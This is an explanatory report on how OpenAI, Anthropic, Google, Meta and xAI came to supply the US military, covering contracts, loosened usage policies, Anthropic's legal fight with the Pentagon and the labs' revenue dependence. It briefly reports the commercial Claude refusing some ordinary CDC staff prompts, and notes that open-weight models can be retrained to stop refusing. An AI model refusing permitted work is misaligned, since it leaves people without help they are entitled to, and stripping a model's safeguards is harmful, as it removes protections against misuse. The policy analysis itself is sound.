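# AI companies as military suppliers and the politics of AI safety in wartime

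## What do frontier AI companies sell to the US military, and what is in dispute?

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The American ones include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. Their main product is the large language model, which learns patterns from huge amounts of text and responds to a user's request, or "prompt", with text, computer code or commands to other software. In 2024 and 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta dropped or narrowed their limits on military work and began supplying the Pentagon (formally the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War).

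These companies also employ safety staff, who evaluate models, design safeguards and advise on whether to release a model. Some of the companies have asked legislators to regulate AI. Having a military customer might make these companies less vocal about regulation. It might also give their safety staff more influence, since armed forces need equipment that works and can refuse to buy what fails a test. Judging these possibilities requires some knowledge of what the Pentagon buys and how much the seller can see or control after the sale.

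### What the models do for a military

Much of what the companies sell is used for desk work on classified material. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic partners with AWS and Palantir to provide AI models* (2024) lists several uses for the models under Anthropic's arrangement with Amazon Web Services and the data-analytics company Palantir, including processing large volumes of data, finding patterns in it, reviewing documents and preparing for operations when time is short. Engineers use the same models to write, test and fix code, and defense contractors build them into the software they sell to the government. By January 2026 Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon also allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence.

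The Pentagon also wants "agentic" systems, in which a model uses other software to carry out a series of steps toward a goal with little supervision. Its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) said the awards it made to four frontier labs in July 2025 were for such systems.

Support for choosing targets is the most contentious use. CDAO listed the Maven Smart System, which commanders use to combine battlefield data and work through possible targets, among the places where Pentagon staff could use AI models. In a court case in June 2026, the Pentagon disclosed that a government version of xAI's model, Grok, had run inside Maven during the war with Iran, while the system supported strikes on some 2,000 targets in 96 hours. That figure is for Maven as a whole, so it doesn't show how much Grok contributed. Targeting support also differs from a fully autonomous weapon, which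 selects and attacks a target without a person deciding, because an analyst who asks a model to rank possible targets can still reject the list.

### One sale, from the model to the user

Anthropic's sale of its model, Claude, is the easiest to follow because the company sued the Pentagon in 2026 and both sides had to put facts on record. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gives the fullest account in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

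Anthropic has the most control at the first stage, the model itself. The commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection. Anthropic trains it to follow human values and intentions, live monitors detect and sometimes block activity that the company considers harmful, and a usage policy sets written rules on what customers may do with the model. Claude Gov, the version for national-security customers that the Pentagon has used since March 2025, has fewer prohibitions in its usage policy and weaker monitoring. Its monitor scores prompts for risk but cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot read the scores. Anthropic also trained Claude Gov to handle classified documents, because the commercial model may refuse to work on them.

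Anthropic then provides the model either to the Pentagon or to a prime contractor, such as Palantir. TechPowerUp's *Anthropic and Palantir Partner to Bring Claude AI Models to AWS* (2024) describes the November 2024 arrangement, in which Claude runs inside Palantir's AI Platform, hosted on Amazon's cloud. Palantir is the integrator, the firm that connects the model to the customer's data and screens. It is the platform partners who agree to Anthropic's usage policy, so its rules apply to a military user indirectly, through another company's contract.

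The cloud providers and the Pentagon test a new model before it goes live. They check its security, give it prompts that imitate real tasks, and compare its behavior with baselines and human answers. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests, but it responds to feedback and requests.

The model then goes onto a classified network. Contractors run some of these networks as "air-gapped" systems, with no connection to the outside. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) records sworn evidence, which the government did not rebut, that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once it runs there. A deployed model does not change on its own, and Anthropic cannot patch it like ordinary software. It has to train a replacement, which then goes through the same testing.

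The user comes last, and is an analyst or a planner whose prompts Anthropic cannot see. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) concludes that the company can influence its models only before operational deployment. As a litigant, Anthropic has every reason to argue this, but the government conceded the narrow technical point by abandoning its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after delivery, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

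On this record, the supplier still has some control, but judges have disagreed about how much that control matters.

The behavior Anthropic trains into Claude, including its refusals, stays with the model when customers use it. In 2025, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of their prompts, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, found it reasonable for the Pentagon to fear deaths if a model refused to cooperate in the middle of an operation. The majority also thought it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

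One episode suggests that an AI company can also learn how the military uses its model by talking to other companies in the supply chain, even when it does not see the prompts. The Pentagon complained that an Anthropic executive, while talking to a software vendor, had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

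Anthropic can shape a model before delivery, decline to supply the next one, and hold its partners to a contract, but it cannot watch or interrupt an operation. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, gives the Pentagon's argument that a vendor creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses. That argument is reasonable when applied to contracts and future supply, but much weaker if the worry is that Anthropic could secretly switch off a model already in use.

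### Contracts, ceilings and usage terms

The July 2025 awards went to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. A contract ceiling is the most the government may spend under an agreement, which can be far more than it has committed or paid. Press reports often blur this distinction. CDO Magazine's *DOD CDAO Partners with AI Firms to Tackle National Security Risks* (2025) reported that the department was providing each company with $200 million, whereas Kelly (2025), in Google's announcement of its award, called it a "$200 million-ceiling contract". The four ceilings total $800 million, but that figure doesn't show how much revenue the companies received. The Pentagon cancelled Anthropic's two-year agreement in its first year.

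Bowden (2025), in *Pentagon Awards Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI Contracts*, describes the awards as contracts to develop prototypes. Ordinary federal contracts follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which has many standard clauses. For prototypes, the Pentagon can instead use an "other transaction" agreement, which is exempt from most of those rules and leaves more terms to negotiation. CDAO cited its own acquisition authority but did not name the type of agreement it used. Bowne (2023), in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*, surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI firms and found that they liked the Pentagon as a customer despite its traditional contracting, and preferred agreements that were quick, flexible and open to negotiation. This flexibility is a drawback for anyone hoping that military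 buying will improve safety, because a negotiated agreement contains only the tests that someone asked for.

Negotiations between Anthropic and the Pentagon broke down over usage terms. Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted an "all lawful uses" term, which lets the military use a model for anything the law allows, regardless of the supplier's policy. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put such a term into every contract for AI services.

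Anthropic and the Pentagon disagree partly about whether the law is a sufficient limit on how the military uses AI. Anthropic argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate, and that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing. The Pentagon answered that a private company should not decide how the military operates. When Anthropic refused the term, the Pentagon issued a supply-chain-risk designation, a formal finding that lets it exclude a supplier's products from its own systems and from its contractors' work for it. A California court ruled against the designation under one statute in August 2026, and the D.C. Circuit upheld it under another in September. By November, the government was opposing Anthropic's request for a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

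### Buying rules and laws

A procurement standard is a requirement that a product or supplier must meet before the government will buy. Congress writes some of these into the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets US defense policy, and the Pentagon writes others. Anthropic met several of these standards, obtaining a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and a high-security authorization under FedRAMP, the federal program that approves cloud services.

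Safety regulation is law that applies to AI developers in general. It might require them to test models, disclose the results, report incidents or submit to audits. A company can avoid a procurement standard by selling to a different customer, but it can't avoid a regulation that way. The buyer can also waive or rewrite its own standard when it is in a hurry, while changing a law usually requires a legislature.

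Clearances and cloud authorizations mostly protect secrets and do little to show whether a model gives sound advice or behaves dangerously. Hegseth's order is also a procurement standard, and it requires suppliers to give up restrictions that at least one of them regarded as a safeguard. Whether military buying helps safety therefore depends on what the Pentagon asks for.

### The muting claim and the leverage claim

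The muting claim is that reliance on the military makes a company less willing to support safety regulation. If it is right, a lab's support for safety bills should weaken after it starts selling to the military, and weaken most at the labs that depend most on those sales. Lobbying records and public positions on particular bills could help test this. A lab that opposed regulation before it had any military customers is poor evidence for the claim, because ordinary commercial interest explains its opposition just as well. A lab that kept backing safety laws while it sold to the Pentagon would count against the claim. Anthropic may be an example, since in its brief it cites its support for state and federal safety legislation.

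Fear can also keep a lab silent when little military revenue is at stake. A leaked memo attributed to Amodei gave Anthropic's support for AI regulation as one reason for the Pentagon's hostility. That is one side's account, but other labs may have reached the same conclusion. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports the view of 17 former officials that the designation could discourage developers from adopting safeguards. Their concern is with safeguards rather than lobbying, but it shows why how much a lab earns from the military may be a bad measure of the pressure on it.

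The leverage claim is that military procurement standards strengthen safety staff inside AI companies. If it is true, contracts or buying rules should require evidence of a model's reliability, and safety staff should gain money, people or a say over releases because the sale depends on that evidence. The best proof would be a lab delaying or changing a model because it would otherwise have failed a military requirement. Extra work for lawyers and network-security engineers would not be enough. The Pentagon's own testing would not be enough either, unless the lab receives the results and changes what it builds because of them.

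Anthropic's two limits complicate this claim. Amodei told the Pentagon that they came from the company's understanding of how its models behave and fail, so technical judgment influenced Anthropic's position. But no procurement standard supported that judgment, and the Pentagon rejected it.

Both claims can be true of one company, because the muting claim is about what a lab does in public politics and the leverage claim is about who has power inside it. A lab could hire more evaluators to satisfy the Pentagon and, in the same year, stop supporting a bill that would bind its whole industry. It might argue that the military's tests make the bill unnecessary.

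### Limited war and long war

War could change both effects, depending on the kind of war. A country fights a limited war for restricted aims, mostly with the forces and suppliers it already has. The US war with Iran that began in February 2026 is a limited war, but it still influenced a court ruling. In April, MeriTalk reported, the D.C. Circuit refused to pause Anthropic's designation, weighing the financial harm to one company against the Pentagon's need to secure AI technology "during an active military conflict".

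A long war with China over Taiwan would give the government control over far more of the economy. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, which the labs depend on, and the fighting would surround it. The Pentagon would also have to replace losses for months or years. During a limited war, a lab can turn down a military contract and rely on its civilian customers for revenue, but in a long war the government might decide who gets scarce chips, or compel supply under the Defense Production Act, which Hegseth had already raised with Anthropic in February 2026. Advocating regulation would then be riskier. Unreliable models would also lead to more deaths, which is a reason to listen to safety staff, though commanders short of time may prefer to skip the tests.

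## How did OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta come to work with the military in 2024 and 2025?

At the start of 2024, OpenAI and Meta banned all military use of their models, Google had pledged not to build AI for weapons, and Anthropic's general usage policy did not allow intelligence analysis. By the end of 2025, all four were supplying the US armed forces or the contractors that equip them. OpenAI replaced its broad ban with a narrower one, Anthropic made exceptions to its policy for selected government customers, Google deleted its list of things it would not build, and Meta exempted the US government from its ban but kept it for others.

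### OpenAI

Until January 10, 2024, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited activity with a high risk of physical harm, and its examples included "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The new version barred users from harming themselves or others and gave "develop or use weapons" as an example, but omitted "military and warfare". OpenAI said the rewrite was meant to make the page clearer and did not announce the deletion, which The Intercept made public in *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024). A company spokesman declined to say whether the ban on harm still covered all military use.

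He later gave a more specific reason. OpenAI was working on cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and it was unclear whether the old rule against "military" use allowed such projects, according to the statement Verdict printed. One sentence permitting defensive cybersecurity would have solved that problem, but OpenAI removed the whole category. The DARPA work therefore better explains why OpenAI reopened the rule than why it made such a broad change.

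Heidy Khlaaf, an engineer who specializes in the safety of autonomous systems, told The Intercept that the new policy emphasized flexibility and legal compliance, and pointed out that much weapons development and warfare is lawful. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, told the publication she could imagine OpenAI supporting the infrastructure of military operations as long as it stayed out of weapons development in the narrow sense, but she thought it would be disingenuous to separate the weapon from the command-and-control systems around it.

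OpenAI's first big defense partnership, with Anduril in December 2024, came close to what Suchman had described. Anduril is a defense technology company that makes drones, sensors and the Lattice software that connects them. In their announcement, reproduced in ASDNews' *Anduril Partners with OpenAI to Advance US AI Leadership* (2024), the companies said they would improve the systems that protect American and allied troops from drones. OpenAI's models would combine urgent battlefield data, reduce the load on human operators and help them judge what was approaching. Axios' *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan* (2024) reported that the companies would train the models on Anduril's data about drone threats and operations.

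Six weeks earlier, OpenAI (2024) had said that its policies prohibited anyone from using its technology to harm people, destroy property or develop weapons. A system that brings down drones destroys property, and the Anduril announcement listed crewed aircraft as well as drones among the threats facing US forces. OpenAI could reply that its model only identifies the target, or that shooting down an attacking drone is self-defense. Both replies are reasonable, but they make the ban narrower than it sounds. OpenAI also said that its Product Policy and National Security teams led a formal review of each proposed use, but did not say what part, if any, its model evaluators played.

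In June 2025 OpenAI gathered its public-sector work into a program called OpenAI for Government and announced a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. OpenAI (2025) described the work as help with administration, such as improving health care for service members and their families, making purchasing data easier to examine, and supporting cyber defense. The Pentagon's description, reported in Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025), was broader and included prototypes for frontline warfighting as well as back-office work. An OpenAI official told the publication that the company's rules still prohibited the development or use of weapons. The two descriptions are compatible because planning, logistics and intelligence all contribute to warfighting without being weapons, so the 2024 wording of the rules allows a lot of military work.

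OpenAI has kept revising its position. It later published principles for national-security and law-enforcement work that it called "an evolution in our approach", citing changes in AI capabilities, safeguards and threats. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) says that democratic societies should be able to use AI to protect people, provided they deploy it in ways that reinforce democratic accountability.

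### Anthropic

Anthropic began with intelligence work in June 2024, when it made two of its models available to US intelligence agencies and other government customers through Amazon's cloud. Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government* describes contractual exceptions that the company made to its usage policy for selected agencies. These allowed legally authorized analysis of foreign intelligence, for instance to combat human trafficking, identify covert influence campaigns or warn of possible military action. The policy's bans on disinformation, the design or use of weapons, censorship and malicious cyber operations stayed in force.

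The exceptions applied only to models at AI Safety Level 2, a tier in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy sets stricter safeguards for models the company considers more dangerous. On paper, a judgment about safety therefore determined which models a government customer could use under the exceptions. This is the kind of authority the leverage claim predicts, except that Anthropic created it without any military buyer asking for it.

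By March 2026 Anthropic had expanded its public text. According to *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026), the company considers an agency's legal powers, the agency's willingness to keep talking to Anthropic, the safeguards against misuse and mistakes, and the extent of independent and democratic oversight. The list of uses that remained banned now included domestic surveillance, which the 2024 announcement had not mentioned. Neither list claimed to be complete, so the addition does not show that the ban was new.

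The public page also understated what Anthropic had agreed to let the Pentagon do. In March 2026 it still listed malicious cyber operations as a prohibited use, although the company's terms for the Pentagon had allowed offensive cyber operations since at least January. Anthropic might answer that a lawful military operation is not malicious, and the page does say that contracts can adapt the restrictions to a customer's mission.

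Anthropic's November 2024 arrangement with Palantir and Amazon gave defense and intelligence agencies access to the Claude 3 and 3.5 models, according to *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts*. Anthropic announced Claude Gov in June 2025, about three months after the Pentagon started using it.

When Anthropic won its own Pentagon agreement that July, it said it would build prototypes adapted to the department's data, work with defense experts to anticipate how adversaries might use AI, and exchange performance data and "operational feedback" with the military. This feedback could matter for safety, because a developer that learns how its model failed in the field can fix the next one, and its evaluators can cite the failure when they argue for more testing. But Anthropic was describing a plan, and it did not say that the Pentagon would require a particular test or that a bad result would delay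 a release.

### Google

Google's restrictions were the oldest. The company adopted its AI principles in 2018, after employees protested against its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon program for analyzing drone footage. Google listed four kinds of AI that it would not design or deploy:

- technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm, unless the benefits substantially outweigh the risks
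- weapons, and other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people or directly help to do so
- surveillance tools that break accepted international norms
- anything built for a purpose that conflicts with human rights or the broadly recognized rules of international law

In the same document, Google said it would continue to work with the armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' health care, and search and rescue.

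On February 4, 2025, Google removed its list of prohibited AI uses, including the specific prohibitions on weapons and surveillance. *Responsible AI*, Google's explanation of the change, replaced the earlier structure with three tenets: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. Two of the old prohibitions survived in a softer form. Google still promised to stay consistent with international law and human rights, and to assess whether a project's benefits substantially outweighed its risks. SiliconANGLE's *Google quietly changes stance on using AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) reported that, in place of the weapons and surveillance prohibitions, the company promised "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms".

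The new text makes it harder for outsiders to check whether Google is following its principles. If Google had built a missile guidance system in 2019, any employee or journalist could have said that it had broken its word. Under the new text, Google could answer that it had weighed the benefits and risks, and nobody outside the company would see that assessment. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil-liberties group, similarly criticized the replacement language as vague in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025).

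Google withdrew its commitments on what customers might do with its models in the same post that announced an expansion of its Frontier Safety Framework, its procedures for handling severe risks from its most capable models. The expanded framework covered theft of the models, misuse of dangerous capabilities, and the risk of an AI system deliberately undermining human control. A lab can become more permissive about military customers without cutting its work on model safety, so its policy on military customers is weak evidence about its safety work, and vice versa.

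Google received its Pentagon award in July 2025. In December, Hegseth announced GenAI.mil, a platform that gives the department's staff access to commercial models, beginning with Google's Gemini. He said staff could use it to do research, format documents and analyze video or images. The 2018 principles would probably have allowed most of that. Image analysis is less clear, because it can be used for archival work or to support a strike. Without the pledge, Google no longer had to distinguish between the two. It also had no published weapons ban to give up when Hegseth demanded "all lawful uses" terms a month later.

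### Meta

Meta's case is different because of how it distributed its Llama models. A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and anyone who has them can run the model. OpenAI normally keeps its weights on computers that it or a partner controls and sells access, so it can monitor use, update the model or close an account. Meta published Llama's weights for download. Mobile World Live noted that the license prohibited military, warfare, nuclear and espionage uses.

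A license of this kind is hard to enforce. The user can run the model on a private network that Meta cannot see and can retrain it to stop refusing requests. Meta would have to discover the breach and sue. It also releases each open version to everyone at once, so it cannot withhold the next one from a user who breaks the license. Anthropic cannot see how Claude Gov is used on an air-gapped network either, but it knows which partners have the model, has contracts with them and can refuse to supply the next version.

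On November 4, 2024, Meta said it was making Llama available to US agencies working on defense and national security, and to their contractors. Gizmodo's *Meta Wants You to Know It Really Loves America* linked the announcement to recent news that Chinese researchers with military ties had adapted a Llama model despite Meta's ban on military use. Clegg (2024), Meta's president of global affairs, argued in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* that responsible use of open models would promote global security and strengthen the US position in the AI race. Meta offered similar access to Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, according to Engadget's *Meta opens its Llama AI models to government agencies for national security*.

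The military could already download Llama's weights, but the announcement gave permission to use them, which matters to large contractors with legal departments. Meta's named partners included Anduril, Booz Allen, Leidos and Lockheed Martin, according to ClearanceJobs' *Meta Opens the Door to AI Innovation for U.S. Government* (2024). Fortune (2024) reported that Scale AI, a contractor in which Meta had invested, was adapting Llama to plan operations and identify adversaries' vulnerabilities. Scale AI's version was called Defense Llama.

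In May 2025, Meta and Anduril announced a project to build headsets that display digital information over a soldier's view of the battlefield. Helping to develop combat equipment brought Meta closer to the military than letting contractors use a model that anyone could download.

### The awards and the Army Reserve officers

On July 14, 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. OpenAI's award was the contract it had announced in June, not a second one. A CDAO official had told Breaking Defense that month that partnerships with other frontier companies would follow within weeks. CDAO said the awards would also help the companies understand national-security needs, which suggests that the Pentagon wanted to influence what the labs built as well as buy what they already had.

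At least two of the awards used the flexible "other transaction" form. Anthropic described its agreement that way, as did the Pentagon's notice for OpenAI, quoted by the contract-tracking service HigherGov. According to the notice, the Pentagon committed $1,999,998 to OpenAI at the time of the award, about 1 percent of the $200 million ceiling. HigherGov's record from March 2026 still showed about $2 million committed, and the end date had moved to June 2027. This weakened Breaking Defense's earlier view that the deal looked firmer than the many Pentagon technology contracts that spread a large headline figure over years of optional work, because it was due to end within about a year. OpenAI may have earned other military revenue through separate agreements, but this one had produced little by March 2026.

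Meta was not among the four companies CDAO chose. CDAO did not explain why, but the most likely reason is that the Pentagon and its contractors could use Llama without paying Meta to build prototypes. The Pentagon also put models from Google, OpenAI and xAI on GenAI.mil, but none from Meta. Meta has instead supplied open models to military contractors and worked with Anduril on headsets.

In June 2025 the Army commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve, in a new unit called Detachment 201 that advises part-time on adopting commercial technology. They were Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer; Kevin Weil, OpenAI's chief product officer; Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer; and Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer. This is a plain conflict of interest, since three of them worked for companies that sell to the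 military. The commissions also suggest that military work benefits the people who run a company's technology, products and research more than those who decide whether a model is safe to release, for whom the Army created no equivalent position.

### Why did they do it?

The companies justify this work by arguing that democracies should stay ahead of authoritarian states, above all China. In July 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for "democratic AI" to defeat "authoritarian AI" (Ma, 2024, *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’*). The Anduril announcement warned that the United States might lose its technological edge. Google described a global competition for AI leadership, and Anthropic wrote about maintaining a technological lead to protect against authoritarian misuse.

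Anthropic and OpenAI both made a serious argument for military work. If American labs refused all of it, China's armed forces would not follow their example, and US forces would be left with weaker tools. But this argument supports military work in general and doesn't establish which uses a company should allow. Anthropic still refused two uses in 2026 that the Pentagon wanted to keep open. The argument also doesn't explain the timing. Bowne cites the Pentagon's 2018 AI strategy, which already warned that Chinese and Russian investment threatened America's military advantage, and Google adopted its weapons pledge that same year.

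By the end of 2024, the Pentagon was readier to buy language models. It had set up Task Force Lima in mid-2023 to assess them, and after almost 18 months of study, Breaking Defense reported, it in effect approved them in December 2024, subject to technical guardrails and precautions. The department also had few alternatives to the commercial labs because, as Bowne observes, civilian industry pays for most AI development, whereas the federal government funded many earlier military technologies. The Pentagon's readiness to buy and its need for outside suppliers are a good explanation for why several companies moved into military work within a short time.

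The companies may also have been responding to each other. Meta opened Llama to defense users on November 4, 2024, Anthropic announced its Palantir arrangement three days later, OpenAI joined Anduril on December 4, and Google dropped its pledge two months after that. None of the companies gave a rival's decision as its reason, and the dates would look much the same if all four had only been responding to the same demand. But each announcement made the next one easier to defend, because employees and critics could no longer say that a respectable AI company didn't do this kind of work.

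Immediate revenue is a weak explanation for why the companies took on military work. Llama was free to download, and the Pentagon had committed only about $2 million to OpenAI's prototype. In August 2025, the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for the whole federal government, announced that OpenAI would provide ChatGPT to agencies for $1 each (GSA, 2025). Companies accept terms like these when they expect bigger contracts or influence later. OpenAI created a government-wide program around its first Pentagon award, which suggests that it was planning for more government work.

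The pursuit of political access fits Google's decision better than those of the other companies. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) noted that Google changed its principles weeks after its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, attended Donald Trump's inauguration. But before Trump won the November 2024 election, OpenAI had already deleted its military ban, Anthropic had written its exceptions and Meta had opened Llama to military use. OpenAI set out its approach to national security on the day the Biden White House published a memorandum on the same subject. A wish to please Trump cannot explain those decisions, though the companies could have been trying to make themselves useful to whoever was in government.

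Meta had a further motive. Fortune read Clegg's post mainly as an attempt to present Meta's version of open-source AI as the right one. Critics could charge that open models helped China, and Meta could now reply that they helped American forces. Military work helps a company in that position argue about regulation, even if it brings in no money. This matters for the muting claim, which usually assumes that dependence on a customer changes what a company says, because Meta may have sought the military as a user to support what it already wanted to say.

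The evidence best supports the explanation that the Pentagon was ready to buy and the companies hoped for future business and standing in Washington. The companies may sincerely believe in a contest with China, and that belief gave them a reason to offer staff and the public, but it doesn't explain why they dropped particular limits when they did.

### What the critics say

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, disputes that these deals make anyone safer. When OpenAI removed its ban, the institute's managing director, Sarah Myers West, told The Intercept that the timing was notable because AI systems were being used in targeting civilians in Gaza. She also said the new language was too vague to show how OpenAI would enforce it. The companies' statements about democratic values don't address her first point, which concerns how armed forces use AI even when their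 governments are elected.

After the July 2025 awards, Khlaaf, by then AI Now's chief AI scientist, argued in DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead* that proper military testing and risk assessment take much longer than the Pentagon had spent on the four contracts, and that commercial models pose greater safety and security risks than models built for military purposes. Based on the four companies' published evaluation results, she thought their models would probably fall short of the standards for critical military systems. She cited xAI's Grok, which had recently praised Adolf Hitler after xAI changed its instructions. She said that a company that can shift a model's views that easily has too much control over the military systems that rely on it, and that an adversary might be able to do the same.

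Khlaaf had no access to the Pentagon's own assessments and was inferring from the speed of the awards and from public results. Prototype awards also come before deployment, so testing could still follow, and Anthropic's court case later showed that the Pentagon and its cloud providers do test new versions of Claude before use. She accepted that some experimental contracts don't need a full assessment, but thought these did because the Pentagon had said they would address critical national-security challenges. Her strongest evidence was that the Pentagon had recently halved its independent operational testing office, which left fewer people to check the companies' claims just as it was buying more of their models.

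The critics and the Pentagon's skeptics both wanted AI outputs verified, despite their different politics. The Marine Corps had told its personnel in 2024 to "distrust and verify all outputs prior to use". Khlaaf wanted the verification done independently and before deployment, while the Marine Corps guidance left it to the person using the model.

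## How much do these companies depend on military money?

Anthropic earns less than 1 percent of its annual revenue from contracts with government agencies, according to the prospectus for its stock-market listing. Mint carried Reuters' report on the figure in *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. Anthropic would not fit the muting claim if that claim required military sales to be a large part of a lab's income. But a government can hurt a company that sells little to it. In June 2026 an order from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off two of its top models for all users.

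### How small the military share is

Reuters saw Anthropic's prospectus at the start of October 2026, and Anthropic filed the public version, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on October 26. Investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus, so its figure for government sales, less than 1 percent of revenue, deserves more trust than a remark to the press. Based on the revenue totals in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 1 percent of Anthropic's revenue was $46 million in 2025 and about $350 million in the twelve months to September 2026. Government sales were below one of those amounts, depending on which period the figure covers.

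The figure may understate Anthropic's military business. It covers contracts with government agencies, but much of the company's military work goes through Palantir and Amazon, whose payments may count as commercial sales. Some government customers had also left by then, because in February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology (quoted in the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*).

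Even so, the government share would have to be many times larger to rival Anthropic's other income. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that the company's five largest customers provided about 25 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic also attributed 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in that period to customers who were violating its policies or terms of service, which is probably several times what it earned from government agencies.

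The Pentagon agreement was small too. Even if the Pentagon had paid the full $200 million in one year instead of two, the payment would have equaled about 2% of Anthropic's run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) at the end of 2025, which AlgeriaTech put at $9 billion. AlgeriaTech put the run rate at $47 billion in May 2026, which would reduce the share to about 0.4%. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026) gave Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion a year, which would reduce it to about 0.3%. OpenAI, whose contract had the same ceiling, told investors that its annualized revenue had reached $50 billion, according to a Reuters source cited in The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026), so the same payment would equal 0.4% of its revenue.

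| Company and date | Revenue at a yearly pace | $200 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, end of 2025 | $9 billion | 2.2% |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | $47 billion | 0.4% |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $68 billion | 0.3% |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | $50 billion | 0.4% |

By the third quarter, Anthropic was taking in $200 million in a little over a day. The contract would have been a larger share of revenue at the end of 2025, shortly before the company had to decide whether to accept the Pentagon's terms, but even then it was at most about 2 percent.

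The OpenAI percentage is also a maximum. By March 2026 the Pentagon had committed about $2 million, or 0.004 percent of a year's revenue at OpenAI's October pace. This excludes any other military income.

Google and Meta are harder to compare because they earn most of their money from advertising and sell much more than AI models. Google's parent company, Alphabet, takes in hundreds of billions of dollars a year, so a $200 million award would be around 0.1 percent of its annual revenue or less. That share excludes whatever the armed forces pay Google for cloud computing and office software. Because Llama is free, Meta's military revenue probably depends more on its headset project with Anduril than on its language models.

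### Companies that do depend on the government

Lockheed Martin, which makes fighter jets and missiles, earns most of its revenue from the US government, and government customers have provided roughly half of Palantir's. Unlike the frontier labs, a company in that position would have to shrink drastically if it fell out with the Pentagon.

xAI is the exception, because of its owner. SpaceX owns xAI, and Mint reports that SpaceX told investors that strong relationships with government agencies were critical to its business. It warned that if they deteriorated it could lose existing work and new opportunities. A quarrel over what the military may do with Grok could therefore endanger rocket launches and satellite services. This gives xAI a reason to accept the Pentagon's terms even if Grok itself earns very little from the military.

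Military demand for AI would have to grow a lot for the other labs to become dependent in the same way. The Pentagon would have to pay Anthropic about $6.8 billion a year to supply a tenth of the company's revenue at its third-quarter pace. That equals 34 contracts that each reached the $200 million ceiling within a year. The Pentagon could afford this on its budget of around a trillion dollars, but the labs compete for its AI spending with drone makers, cloud providers and integrators such as Palantir. The labs' commercial sales are also growing. Unless that growth slows sharply, Anthropic could sell far more to the military and still see the military's share of its revenue fall.

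### Exposure through partners and customers

Anthropic depends much less on military money than on companies that sell to the government. Cloud providers handled 48 percent of its revenue between January and September 2026, according to ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026). Fried names them as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and notes that they also invest in Anthropic, supply its computing and compete with it. If one of them protected its government business by no longer offering Claude, Anthropic would lose far more than the Pentagon ever agreed to pay it.

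The supply-chain-risk designation covers only contractors' work for the Pentagon, so Amazon can still sell Claude to a bank. But a contractor with military and civilian divisions may find it easier to drop Claude everywhere than to run two sets of software and prove to the Pentagon that they are separate. Anthropic would record this as a lost commercial sale, even though a military decision caused it.

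The dispute may also worry customers with no military work. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors the dispute could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases, or to demand extra contractual protections. Those protections can cost Anthropic money even if the customer stays. For example, a bank that fears losing access to Claude might insist on a right to cancel early, which would make Anthropic's future income less certain.

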